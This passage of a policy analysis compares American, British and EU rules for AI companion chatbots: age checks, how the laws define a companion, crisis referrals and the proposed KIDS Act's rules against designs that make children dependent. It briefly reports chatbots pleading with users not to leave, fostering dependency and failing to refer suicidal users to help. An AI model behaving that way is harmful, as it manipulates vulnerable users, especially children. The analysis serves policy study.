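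If the app offers all 45,000 flagged adults a document check and a third refuse, 15,000 adults will lose a legal service. To keep it, the other 30,000 will have to link their identity to an account that may contain sexual role-play or things they have confessed to nobody else.

### The case for and against age checks

The argument for age checks is strongest for explicit content. By the companies' own account, self-declaration has failed. eSafety found that 4% of 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a chatbot said it had talked to them about kissing or sex, and another 3% said it had shown them a sexual image or video. These figures cover assistants as well as companions, and talking about a kiss isn't necessarily harmful. But a company that sells explicit role-play has little reason to object to a requirement to check whether its customers are adults.

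The evidence is less clear for companionship in general. In eSafety's survey, 47% of children who had used a chatbot said one had made them feel something negative, such as worry or embarrassment, while 85% said one had made them feel something positive. The British government's progress statement also says that AI tools have helped some young people through difficult times. An age limit for all companion apps would remove some of that help, whereas a limit on explicit features would preserve most of it.

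#### Privacy and adult access

The developers of these apps may be reading users' chats. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion. Campo admitted to the Bureau that neither claim was true and that he could open every conversation and photo. It would be reckless to also give such a site a passport for an age check. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a large company's records may end up with a new owner.

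Regulators can reduce this risk and still require age checks. An outside service, an app store or a phone could confirm that the user is over 18 and tell the companion app nothing else, so the app would never need the document. Someone would still have to hold or examine the evidence of age, and users would have to trust the two companies not to combine their records.

Adults also have an interest in using fiction and romance that are legal without asking permission, which is another reason to limit age checks to the features that need them, on both companion apps and general assistants.

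#### Displacement

Cristina López G., a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that "you don't eliminate demand" by banning sites one by one. The interviews support her view, as does Chub AI's suggestion that Australians use a VPN. Britain has promised measures against circumvention, but a lawyer at Pinsent Masons warns that checking the ages of VPN users "could undermine the purpose of the service", which is to protect privacy.

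Age checks may still be worthwhile if some minors move to unchecked sites, but the case for them is weaker. Suppose that one in five of the 90,000 minors caught by the invented app moves to an unchecked site, and the rest stop. The unchecked site would have to be five times as harmful to each child to cancel out the benefit. If half of them moved, it would have to be twice as harmful. This assumes that those who stopped lost nothing of value. Nobody has measured the share who move or the difference in harm, but a "perfect suicide partner" suggests that the difference could be very large for a few children.

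#### Design before age limits

Some child-safety groups want to put product design first. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, warns that blanket bans risk "creating the illusion of safety" while unsafe and addictive designs remain. It was writing about online services in general, but the argument also fits companions well. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) considers how a relationship with a chatbot may gradually become harmful even if no single message would break a rule. An age check does not protect the minors it misses, or a lonely 19-year-old who passes it.

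The four Australian answers support this view. According to eSafety, three of the companies did not refer users who mentioned self-harm to sources of help. A company can fix that for all users without knowing their ages, and it can likewise stop its chatbot from pleading with people who try to leave.

A service can apply protections meant only for children if it knows which users are children. Character.AI gave under-18s a stricter model, fewer characters and a notice after an hour's use. Children who had entered an adult's birth date got none of these. eSafety concluded that the lack of robust age checks limited what such measures could achieve.

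It therefore makes sense to require crisis support and honest design on every chatbot first, and to check ages where a company offers explicit content. Small sites will be the hardest to hold to either rule. Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks, far less time than Ofcom has already spent on Joi.com. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. If he is right, developers who check ages will lose customers to those who don't, unless regulators pursue the others as well.

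## Whom the American companion chatbot laws cover

Many American states have written separate laws for companion chatbots, so they have had to define the term. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such states on 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. The number depends on which laws qualify, since the Congressional Research Service also lists a Tennessee chatbot law. California and New York have since passed second, stricter laws to protect children, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

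### What makes a chatbot a companion

A law can define a companion chatbot by what its maker intends or advertises, how it is designed, what it can do, or how people use it. The state definitions mostly rely on design and ability, and none of those described here depends on what share of users want company.

New York's 2025 law defines AI companions by their design. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) describes a companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering earlier sessions and preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law joins these three criteria with "and", so a product must meet all of them to count as a companion. The law exempts chatbots that a business uses solely for customer service or internal work. It also exempts systems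 "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which makes the company's own description part of the test. It has no exemption for games or voice assistants.

California starts from ability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers an AI system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It has three exclusions:

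- a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance;
- a video-game character that can talk only about the game;
- a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker that does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

For all other chatbots, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the laws cover it. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition of a companion chatbot to cover some general assistants, because an assistant that remembers past conversations can meet social needs if a user asks it to.

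The words "used only for" in SB 243 come closest to a test of actual use, but the law doesn't specify whether they refer to what customers do with a bot or what the business offers it for. Under the first reading, a productivity bot could lose its exemption once people started confiding in it, while under the second, the company's stated purpose would matter much more.

Washington's 2026 law resembles California's, but it defines companion chatbots by their humanlike features, without California's reference to social needs, according to the text quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how broadly Washington's law applies. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the law's many exclusions suggest that legislators wanted a narrow definition, while one on LexBlog warns that the law may cover products they did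 not have in mind. Commentary from IAPP suggests that an ordinary company's friendly chatbot could count as a "companion" if the company uses it to build brand loyalty.

Tobey and colleagues report that five other states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have broader laws, which cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is about as broad but protects only users under 18. It applies to generative AI that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It includes the 2025 definition of a companion as one example but omits that definition's exemptions.

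### Four products under the definitions

Courts may read some of these laws differently, but their wording suggests the following results.

| Product | New York, 2025 | California | Colorado and four other states | New York, 2026 (minors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion, such as Replika | Covered if it asks about feelings unprompted | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Library of user-made characters, such as Character.AI | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |
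| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | Probably exempt | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Video-game character | Covered only if it meets all three tests | Exempt if it can discuss only the game | Depends on each state's exceptions | Covered if generative AI writes its replies |

The difference between the New York and California laws is clearest for general assistants. In New York, OpenAI can cite its finding that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection as evidence that it designed the product primarily for other purposes. The figure is much less useful in California, where coverage depends on whether ChatGPT can meet someone's social needs, and some people already rely on it for that.

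New York's 2025 law is hard to apply to character libraries, where the company designs the app but users design the characters. A "parent" character may ask how the user is feeling, while a "mafia boss" may only ask for money. The law doesn't make clear whether the "system" is the whole app or a single character. If it is the whole app, a few characters that ask about users' feelings could bring all the others under the law.

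### Changing the product or its description

Suppose the makers of Wrenna, the hypothetical girlfriend app, want to avoid these laws. In New York, they could keep its memory and romantic advertisements and still fall outside the 2025 definition if they programmed it never to ask about feelings unless the user mentions them first. Relabelling it a productivity tool wouldn't be enough, because the exemption requires the design to match the marketing.

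A new label would achieve even less in California. Wrenna's makers could call it a game character, but it could then talk only about the game. They could also remove its memory of earlier conversations, which would take it outside the law as Eichen and Leong read it. The law's wording leaves some doubt about that reading, since "including" might introduce examples rather than requirements. But an app that forgets its users between conversations works poorly as a girlfriend, so this change would hurt the company far more than the one in New York.

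Read literally, California's game exemption covers only characters that cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, even if the game's story is about those topics. An AI detective investigating a suicide could therefore count as a companion chatbot, while a shopkeeper in the same game would be exempt.

New York's 2026 law makes it harder for companies to avoid coverage by redesigning a chatbot. It exempts a customer-service or efficiency chatbot only if the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics, so the exemption doesn't cover a bank's chatbot that will advise a teenager on a break-up.

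Companies can avoid most duties under California's second law, Adam's Law, in a different way, by excluding children. They then need only check ages and publish a description of how they do so. Companion companies may well choose this option, but companies that make general assistants want students as customers, so most of the law's detailed duties could end up applying to general assistants. That would fit the law's origins, since it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

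### Disclosure and crisis support

All twelve states in Tobey and colleagues' count require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, but the states differ on when. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not be given more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Washington goes further by requiring companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone.

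Visits to mixed-use platforms such as Character.AI last about six minutes on average, so New York's repeat notices will mostly reach unusually heavy users. These users may most need a reminder, but the Congressional Research Service cites researchers who warn that constant reminders could harm vulnerable users. Other users may learn to ignore the reminders.

The twelve states also require a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. California bars companies from letting a chatbot engage with users without one and requires them to publish its details. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such messages and refer users to a crisis service, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1701 — Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). Oregon expects companies to follow clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

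### Extra rules for minors

Most of the twelve laws add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for continued use. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's do not include them. The protections usually apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so in some circumstances.

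#### California

Adam's Law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the children's protections. For a phone app, the age will mostly come from the operating system, which collects it at account setup and passes an age bracket to the app. Where that signal is missing, as on many websites, the state attorney general's forthcoming rules will set the standard for determining age. Eichen and Leong report that under the draft rules, companies can't rely on users to state their own age.

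A company that lets children use its chatbot must switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the law allows some exceptions for memory, especially from age 16. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) also lists fourteen kinds of conduct that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, asking for purchases to keep a relationship going, and discouraging a child from taking breaks. The last rule would cover many of the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, but it doesn't protect adults.

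SB 243 already requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours and to take reasonable measures against sexual content. Adam's Law removes those duties when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of their replacements do not begin until July. Under the text as enacted, California will have weaker rules for minors during those six months. The general crisis duty will remain, and companies have little reason to remove safeguards they will soon need again.

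#### New York

New York's 2026 law bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors. Some bans, such as those on promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret, are hard to object to. Others cover a lot of ordinary conversation. A chatbot cannot suggest that it is a fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions, so a 17-year-old apparently could not question an AI Abraham Lincoln for a history project. It also cannot flatter users or present anything as its personal opinion.

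New York's law also forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session. A homework helper could not adjust for dyslexia that a student had mentioned previously. More worryingly, if a child talked about suicide yesterday, a chatbot could not use that to respond more carefully today. California's memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. New York's has none, though the state's attorney general can issue regulations and might be able to address the problem.

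The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the twelve features only to users it has determined to be adults by a permitted method. Someone who refuses an age check should therefore get the children's version. The company must offer more than one method, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Because companies cannot offer the features without checking age, the law also removes much of their incentive to avoid learning that users are children.

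### Who enforces the laws

SB 243 lets someone who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a chatbot failed five times to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, and each failure counted as a violation that injured the user, the user could recover at least $5,000.

Children and their parents can also sue under Adam's Law for actual damages, legal fees and court orders against the company. But the law sets no minimum sum per violation, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. In New York, the attorney general handles enforcement and can seek up to $15,000 a day under the 2025 law, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement*. The 2026 law allows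 penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and lets a court order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on them.

States have so far brought their most prominent chatbot cases under older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Under consumer-protection law, a state can challenge what a company said about its product without first proving that the product is a companion. Also, nine of the twelve companion laws have not yet taken effect.

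### What companies have to report

California's and New York's laws do not require companies to report how many people use their chatbots for friendship, romance or stories. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require each company to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report containing only the number of crisis referrals its chatbots made and the company's protocols.

Referral counts are useful but easy to misread. A company that reports 40,000 referrals might have one million users or 100 million. If the number doubles the next year, more users may be in distress, or the software may have become better at recognising distress. The figures would be far more informative if companies also reported their number of users and an estimate of how many cases the software misses, and they could do this without revealing what anyone wrote.

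Adam's Law came closer to requiring evidence of actual use. A June 2026 version would have required companies to consider "empirical data from actual use" when assessing risks to children, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). It would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law contains neither provision. Companies must still assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, but they can do so with benchmarks and other evaluations. Those tests may show how the chatbot answers a lonely 14-year-old, but they don't measure how many such children use it every night.

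Independent audits will start by 2029, and the attorney general will receive a summary of each. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Replika's 250,000 subscribers in 2023 would bring in about $20 million a year at today's lowest listed annual price. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it means auditors will probably examine the biggest general assistants years before most dedicated companion apps.

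### Federal bills

Congress has considered several bills but had done little to regulate AI as of late October 2026, according to Levy. The Congressional Research Service compared the bills' definitions in August, and two of those definitions show how much the wording matters.

The House version of the CHAT Act covers software that "exists for the primary purpose" of simulating friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. This would include Replika but almost certainly not ChatGPT. Character.AI could make a reasonable case, based on the evidence about its popular characters, that its primary purpose is entertainment. A definition based on primary purpose therefore relies mostly on how companies label their products, which they can easily choose.

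The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee has approved, covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A chatbot can meet this test by presenting a persistent persona as a "fictional character", as Character.AI does. It can also meet it through conversations in which users make emotional disclosures. This second criterion depends on what users do, so the bill could cover ChatGPT when the father of a sick child begins to confide in it. The bill would require age verification, so he might have to prove his age because he confided in the chatbot.

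Other proposals concern parental controls, the use of minors' data, or chatbots that claim professional licences. They avoid some of the difficulty of classifying chatbots. For example, a company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be a doctor without deciding whether it is a companion.

### Pre-emption and free speech

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The main argument for pre-empting the state companion chatbot laws is that companies otherwise face rules that differ from state to state. The four products above suggest this argument has some merit, since a small developer may need a lawyer to find out which states count its chatbot as a companion.

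The states can reply that Congress has not offered a replacement, and that their rules sometimes converge. Eichen and Leong expect Colorado and California to accept mostly the same age-estimation methods. A company can also meet several states' requirements by following the strictest version everywhere, but New York's restrictions on fictional characters would make that unattractive.

An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on free speech and interstate commerce grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. States with onerous rules could also lose federal funds under the order. The order does not have the force of an act of Congress, so it cannot cancel the companion laws on its own.

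The free-speech objection seems weakest against crisis referrals and notices that a chatbot is AI, though even these require companies to say something. New York's 2026 law is more open to the objection because it restricts opinions, flattery and fictional characters. The state could defend the law as a rule about product design, and point out that Judge Conway declined in the Garcia case to hold, at that stage, that chatbot output was speech. But a ban on playing a living fictional character looks very much like a restriction on fiction. A rule that barred chatbots from claiming to be real people outside a story would protect children from deception and be easier to defend.

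The bans are also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company facing $25,000 per violation may make its chatbot curt with all teenagers, including those who need encouragement to talk to a parent.

### A general duty of care

Legislators could avoid such long lists by imposing a duty of care, which would require companies to protect users from unreasonable risks but let the companies decide how. Earlier versions of Adam's Law would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor, according to the bill's legislative history as published by CalMatters (2026). The final law does not include that duty.

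A duty of care is attractive because it is based on foreseeable use. A company could not defend itself by showing that it sold its chatbot as entertainment, or that the chatbot's way of discouraging a child from leaving was not among the fourteen on the list. The duty would also cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

Critics object that companies would not know in advance what the duty required. The Reason Foundation's submission *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues for objective requirements that refer to particular product features. California's trade associations made almost the opposite complaint, calling Adam's Law "overly prescriptive". Both complaints are reasonable, but addressing one tends to make the other worse. An open-ended duty is riskiest for start-ups, which have fewer lawyers and less money to defend a case. OpenAI,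 by contrast, publicly supported Adam's Law.

A strict duty could also amount to a ban. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Connecticut has since passed a similar rule, according to Tobey and colleagues. Almost any language model can produce something harmful if a user tries hard enough, so a court that read "capable" literally would leave minors with few chatbots to use. A duty of reasonable care is less strict, because it allows some failures if the company has tested its product and acted on the results.

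Adam's Law keeps a narrower requirement that companies reasonably mitigate any risk to children that their own assessments identify. A company that looks hard for signs of emotional dependence may therefore have to do more than one that barely looks. To counter this, the law requires companies to describe their methods, and later requires audits of the larger ones. A modest duty of care would do more, because it would make a company responsible for an obvious risk it ignored, whether or not the risk appeared in its assessment. Specific rules on crisis referrals, romantic advances to children and pleas for users not to leave could accompany that duty, so that companies would know the minimum they had to do.

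## The European proposal to regulate design that creates dependency

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the KIDS Act. It would require companies whose chatbots are accessible to children to avoid designs likely to make those children emotionally dependent. This is a narrower version of the general duty of care that California's legislators dropped from Adam's Law. The EU had no law specifically about AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament's research service in May, and it won't have one unless the proposal passes. Apart from data-protection law, under which Italy fined Luka, the most relevant existing rules are in the EU's AI Act, much of which depends on what companies say their products are for.

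### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The definition doesn't mention how people actually use the system. But because advertising counts, the makers of Wrenna, the invented app, could not advertise it as a girlfriend and then rely on the word "entertainment" in their terms.

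The Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. This definition could cover a lonely person confiding in a storytelling app. However, the duties to plan for such misuse apply only to "high-risk" systems, which companion apps usually are not.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because it falls under product-safety law. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, such as recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring and policing. Companionship is not among them, but software that infers emotions from biometric data is. A user could become equally attached to a companion that detects sadness in her voice and to one that detects it in her messages, but only the first could qualify as high-risk. Product-safety law covers goods such as toys and medical devices, so a chatbot inside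 a doll, or one sold as a treatment for depression, might be high-risk when the same chatbot in an ordinary phone app is not.

The Act therefore requires a company to consider foreseeable misuse only if its system is already high-risk, which depends largely on the system's declared purpose. According to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Commission then proposed to postpone them. The delay would make little difference to companion apps that the rules don't cover.

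#### Manipulation and disclosure

The Act's prohibitions apply whatever a system's purpose, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, confirmed in 2025 that they were already in force. Two of the bans in Article 5 could apply to companions:

- A company may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
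- A company may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in order to distort their behaviour materially.

Both bans also require that the practice causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so an authority need not prove that the company intended it. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, and a lonely adult with a job and a home would be hard to fit under "social or economic situation".

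*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 5 of the AI Act is of limited use against companion apps because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative and the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The Act's preamble does mention psychological health and harm that builds up over time, so the problem is probably more in proving such harm than in the wording.

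The Act's main disclosure duty took effect in August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. It is obvious on an app that advertises an "AI girlfriend", so the duty adds little there. Anyone using an emotion-recognition system must also inform the people exposed to it.

### What the KIDS Act would require

The proposal's full name is "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. It covers social media, video platforms, online games, app stores and two kinds of chatbot, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds the boundary between the two kinds hard to predict, but notes that it matters little because both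 have the same duties. OpenAI might benefit under New York's 2025 law from showing that ChatGPT is an assistant, but it would gain nothing by doing so under the proposal, which applies to either kind of chatbot if minors can access it. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new obligations.

Under Article 14, providers of either kind would have to:

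- avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop the chatbot, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards;
- let parents enable and control access for children under 13.

The proposal would prohibit AI companions built into social networks, video platforms or games from turning on automatically for minors or being shown to them prominently. It would also require an easy way for minors to opt out.

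These duties apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). A company that never checks ages would therefore have to treat every user as a child, much as under New York's 2026 law.

#### Ages

The proposal would set no minimum age for chatbots. On the social media and video services it covers, children under 13 generally could not have an account, those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited one supervised by a parent, and older teenagers could open their own. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026), Galissaire asks why an 11-year-old may talk to a companion under parental control but not hold a social media account. She accepts that there may be good reasons but wants evidence for them.

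Her evidence on parents comes from a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, conducted in June for the think tank interface. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Parents cannot supervise conversations they don't know about, but if a chatbot were blocked until a parent allowed access, they would at least learn that their child wanted to use it.

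The age rules may become stricter. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* records its earlier call for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. A report ordered by the Commission was closer to the proposal, recommending that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

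#### Enforcement and next steps

National regulators and, where relevant, the Commission's AI Office supervise the AI Act, and they would also enforce the chatbot rules. Data-protection authorities would keep their powers over personal data. This arrangement avoids creating a new agency, but one feature could fall under several laws and regulators.

The proposal may be difficult to apply to the companies that make companion apps. None of the five apps that the AI Accountability Lab audited came from a company based in the EU or Britain, and only Replika's maker had appointed the EU representative that data-protection law requires. The proposal also exempts micro and small businesses from monitoring risks after release. Nomi told the Australian regulator that it had seven employees, so it might qualify for the exemption, depending on its finances. Monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal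 dependency that develops slowly, and children can become as attached to a small company's chatbot as to a large company's.

The public could comment on the proposal until 26 November 2026. The European Commission will pass a summary of the responses to the Parliament and the Council, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Both must agree on a text before it becomes law, and they can change any of these provisions.

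The Commission has since proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. Article 14 protects only minors, so adults would have to rely on consumer law, including any final version of the Digital Fairness Act.

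### A chatbot that says "I missed you"

Suppose a 14-year-old opens Wrenna, which greets her with "I missed you. Are you still sad about your friend?" She knows that Wrenna is software, so the AI Act's disclosure rule has served its purpose.

To use Article 5, an authority would have to show that the greeting, or the pattern it belongs to, distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause her significant harm. Her age makes the ban on exploiting vulnerability easier to use, since it doesn't require proof of a purposefully manipulative technique. The harm would still be hard to prove. In the farewell study, even the most effective tactic kept adults chatting for only about 80 seconds longer. Wrenna's makers would not have to prepare a defence in advance, because the rules on risk management don't apply to them.

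Under the KIDS Act, they would need answers before release. If they had not established that the girl was an adult, they would have to treat her as a child. The question about her friend draws on yesterday's conversation, so it would break the default rule on memory unless safety required it. Ordinary sadness about a friend probably would not meet that exception, but if she had mentioned suicide, the chatbot could take that into account.

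"I missed you" is harder to judge. The app could say it to anyone who had been away for a day, without remembering anything they wrote. It clearly simulates a relationship, but Wrenna's makers could argue that one affectionate greeting is unlikely to make a child dependent. To support this, they would need to test the greeting over many conversations, with children of different ages in mind, and compare it with a plain "Welcome back". After release, they would also need to check whether children who heard it came back more often and whether they were glad they had. Many companies would remove the line for minors, which takes almost no effort.

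Where Wrenna's greeting came from matters less under the KIDS Act than under the AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Roeingh sees a gap because Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, and training can produce clingy replies that nobody planned. But the duty covers a system's behaviour as well as its features, so Wrenna's makers would be responsible for the greeting even if the system had learned it from romance novels.

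### When does attachment become dependency?

As Roeingh reads the proposal, a chatbot may comfort a lonely teenager, and the provider has to avoid only simulated relationships that are likely to create dependency. This makes the proposal narrower than the statement by Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, as reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU Kids Act Targets Overly Friendly AI Chatbots").

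The proposal therefore depends heavily on how dependency is defined. Time spent is the easiest measure and probably the worst. A 16-year-old who spends two hours on Sunday writing a fantasy story with a chatbot may be perfectly happy to stop, while another who chats for ten minutes each night may be unable to sleep without it. Distress at stopping would identify the second teenager, but people can also be sad when something harmless ends, such as a good book. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment counted only users whose attachment seemed to harm their lives. That definition is closer to the harm that worries legislators, but a company can rarely tell from its chats whether a child has stopped meeting friends.

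Children's own accounts are limited evidence of dependence. In the French survey, 59% of the teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns that this is not evidence of addiction. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek a companion.

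Even the number of children who use companions is uncertain. The survey found that 16% of French 11- and 12-year-olds used them regularly. That is twice the share of Australian children aged 10 to 17 who told eSafety they had ever used one. Use may differ between the two countries, but the children surveyed probably also had different products in mind.

The word "likely" is also a problem, because it could refer to the risk for one user or for all users together. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use an app and its affectionate greetings make 1,000 of them dependent. Each teenager has only a 1% chance of becoming dependent, but it is practically certain that some will. If legislators mean the risk for one user, they will permit a feature that harms 1,000 teenagers, and if they mean the risk across all users, they may prohibit almost any warm chatbot with enough users. They could avoid this by setting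 a threshold, or by requiring companies to weigh the number and severity of cases against the benefits and to consider whether a less risky design would provide the same comfort.

#### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly like that the proposal would make companies act before children are harmed. EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act*, an official page for young people, says, "Platforms will need to prove that their services are safe." 5Rights Foundation's *EU says tech firms must prove safety before accessing children* had welcomed the same idea in the July report as "a win for children's rights". However, a provider that assesses its own chatbot has an interest in the result. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supports putting companions and general chatbots under the same rules but wants clearer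 definitions and independent verification.

OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* calls for a more flexible approach, with "proportionate safeguards", privacy-preserving age checks and recognition of AI's benefits. The company would bear much of the cost of a stricter rule, but it has a point about proportion. If a provider cannot tell which warm replies are lawful, it may make all its replies cold, and children with nobody else to talk to could lose the most.

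Other critics think the protection should also cover adults. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* includes a call for "disincentives for users of all ages" to become dependent on AI that replaces human company. Adults are entitled to choose an affectionate chatbot, so a rule against chatbots pleading with them not to leave would be easier to justify than a rule against affection.

### What a test over time would need

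Roeingh's examples of where dependency may begin include a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A company can test for some of these behaviours in an afternoon by having testers pose as children and count how often the chatbot does these things, or over several days if its replies change with familiarity. The Commission took a similar approach when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It pointed to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, and did not have to diagnose individual users.

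Warmth, memory and messages such as "I missed you" need a longer test, because they may help users at first and harm them later. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues offers a model, but its participants were adults, and four weeks may be too short to show the effects of a relationship that a teenager keeps up for a year.

Such a test would also have to be large. In that trial, the dependency pattern (wanting the chatbot more while liking it less) was only about four percentage points more common with a warm version. Suppose 20% of children show this pattern with a plain chatbot and 24% with a warm one. Researchers would need about 1,680 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 63% dropped out within a year, as in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers would have to start with about 9,100 children in total. They would need even more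 to learn whether 10-year-olds react differently from 17-year-olds.

Few companion companies have that many identified child users or the staff to run such a study. It would also be wrong to give children a clingy chatbot for a year to study the effects. If an app already says "I missed you", researchers could more safely remove the greeting for a randomly chosen half of its young users and check whether they sleep better, see friends more often or find it easier to stop. Researchers would need consent from the children and their parents, and should decide in advance which result would require the company to remove the greeting for everyone. They should also report results separately for the loneliest children, since an average could hide both the greatest benefit and the greatest harm.

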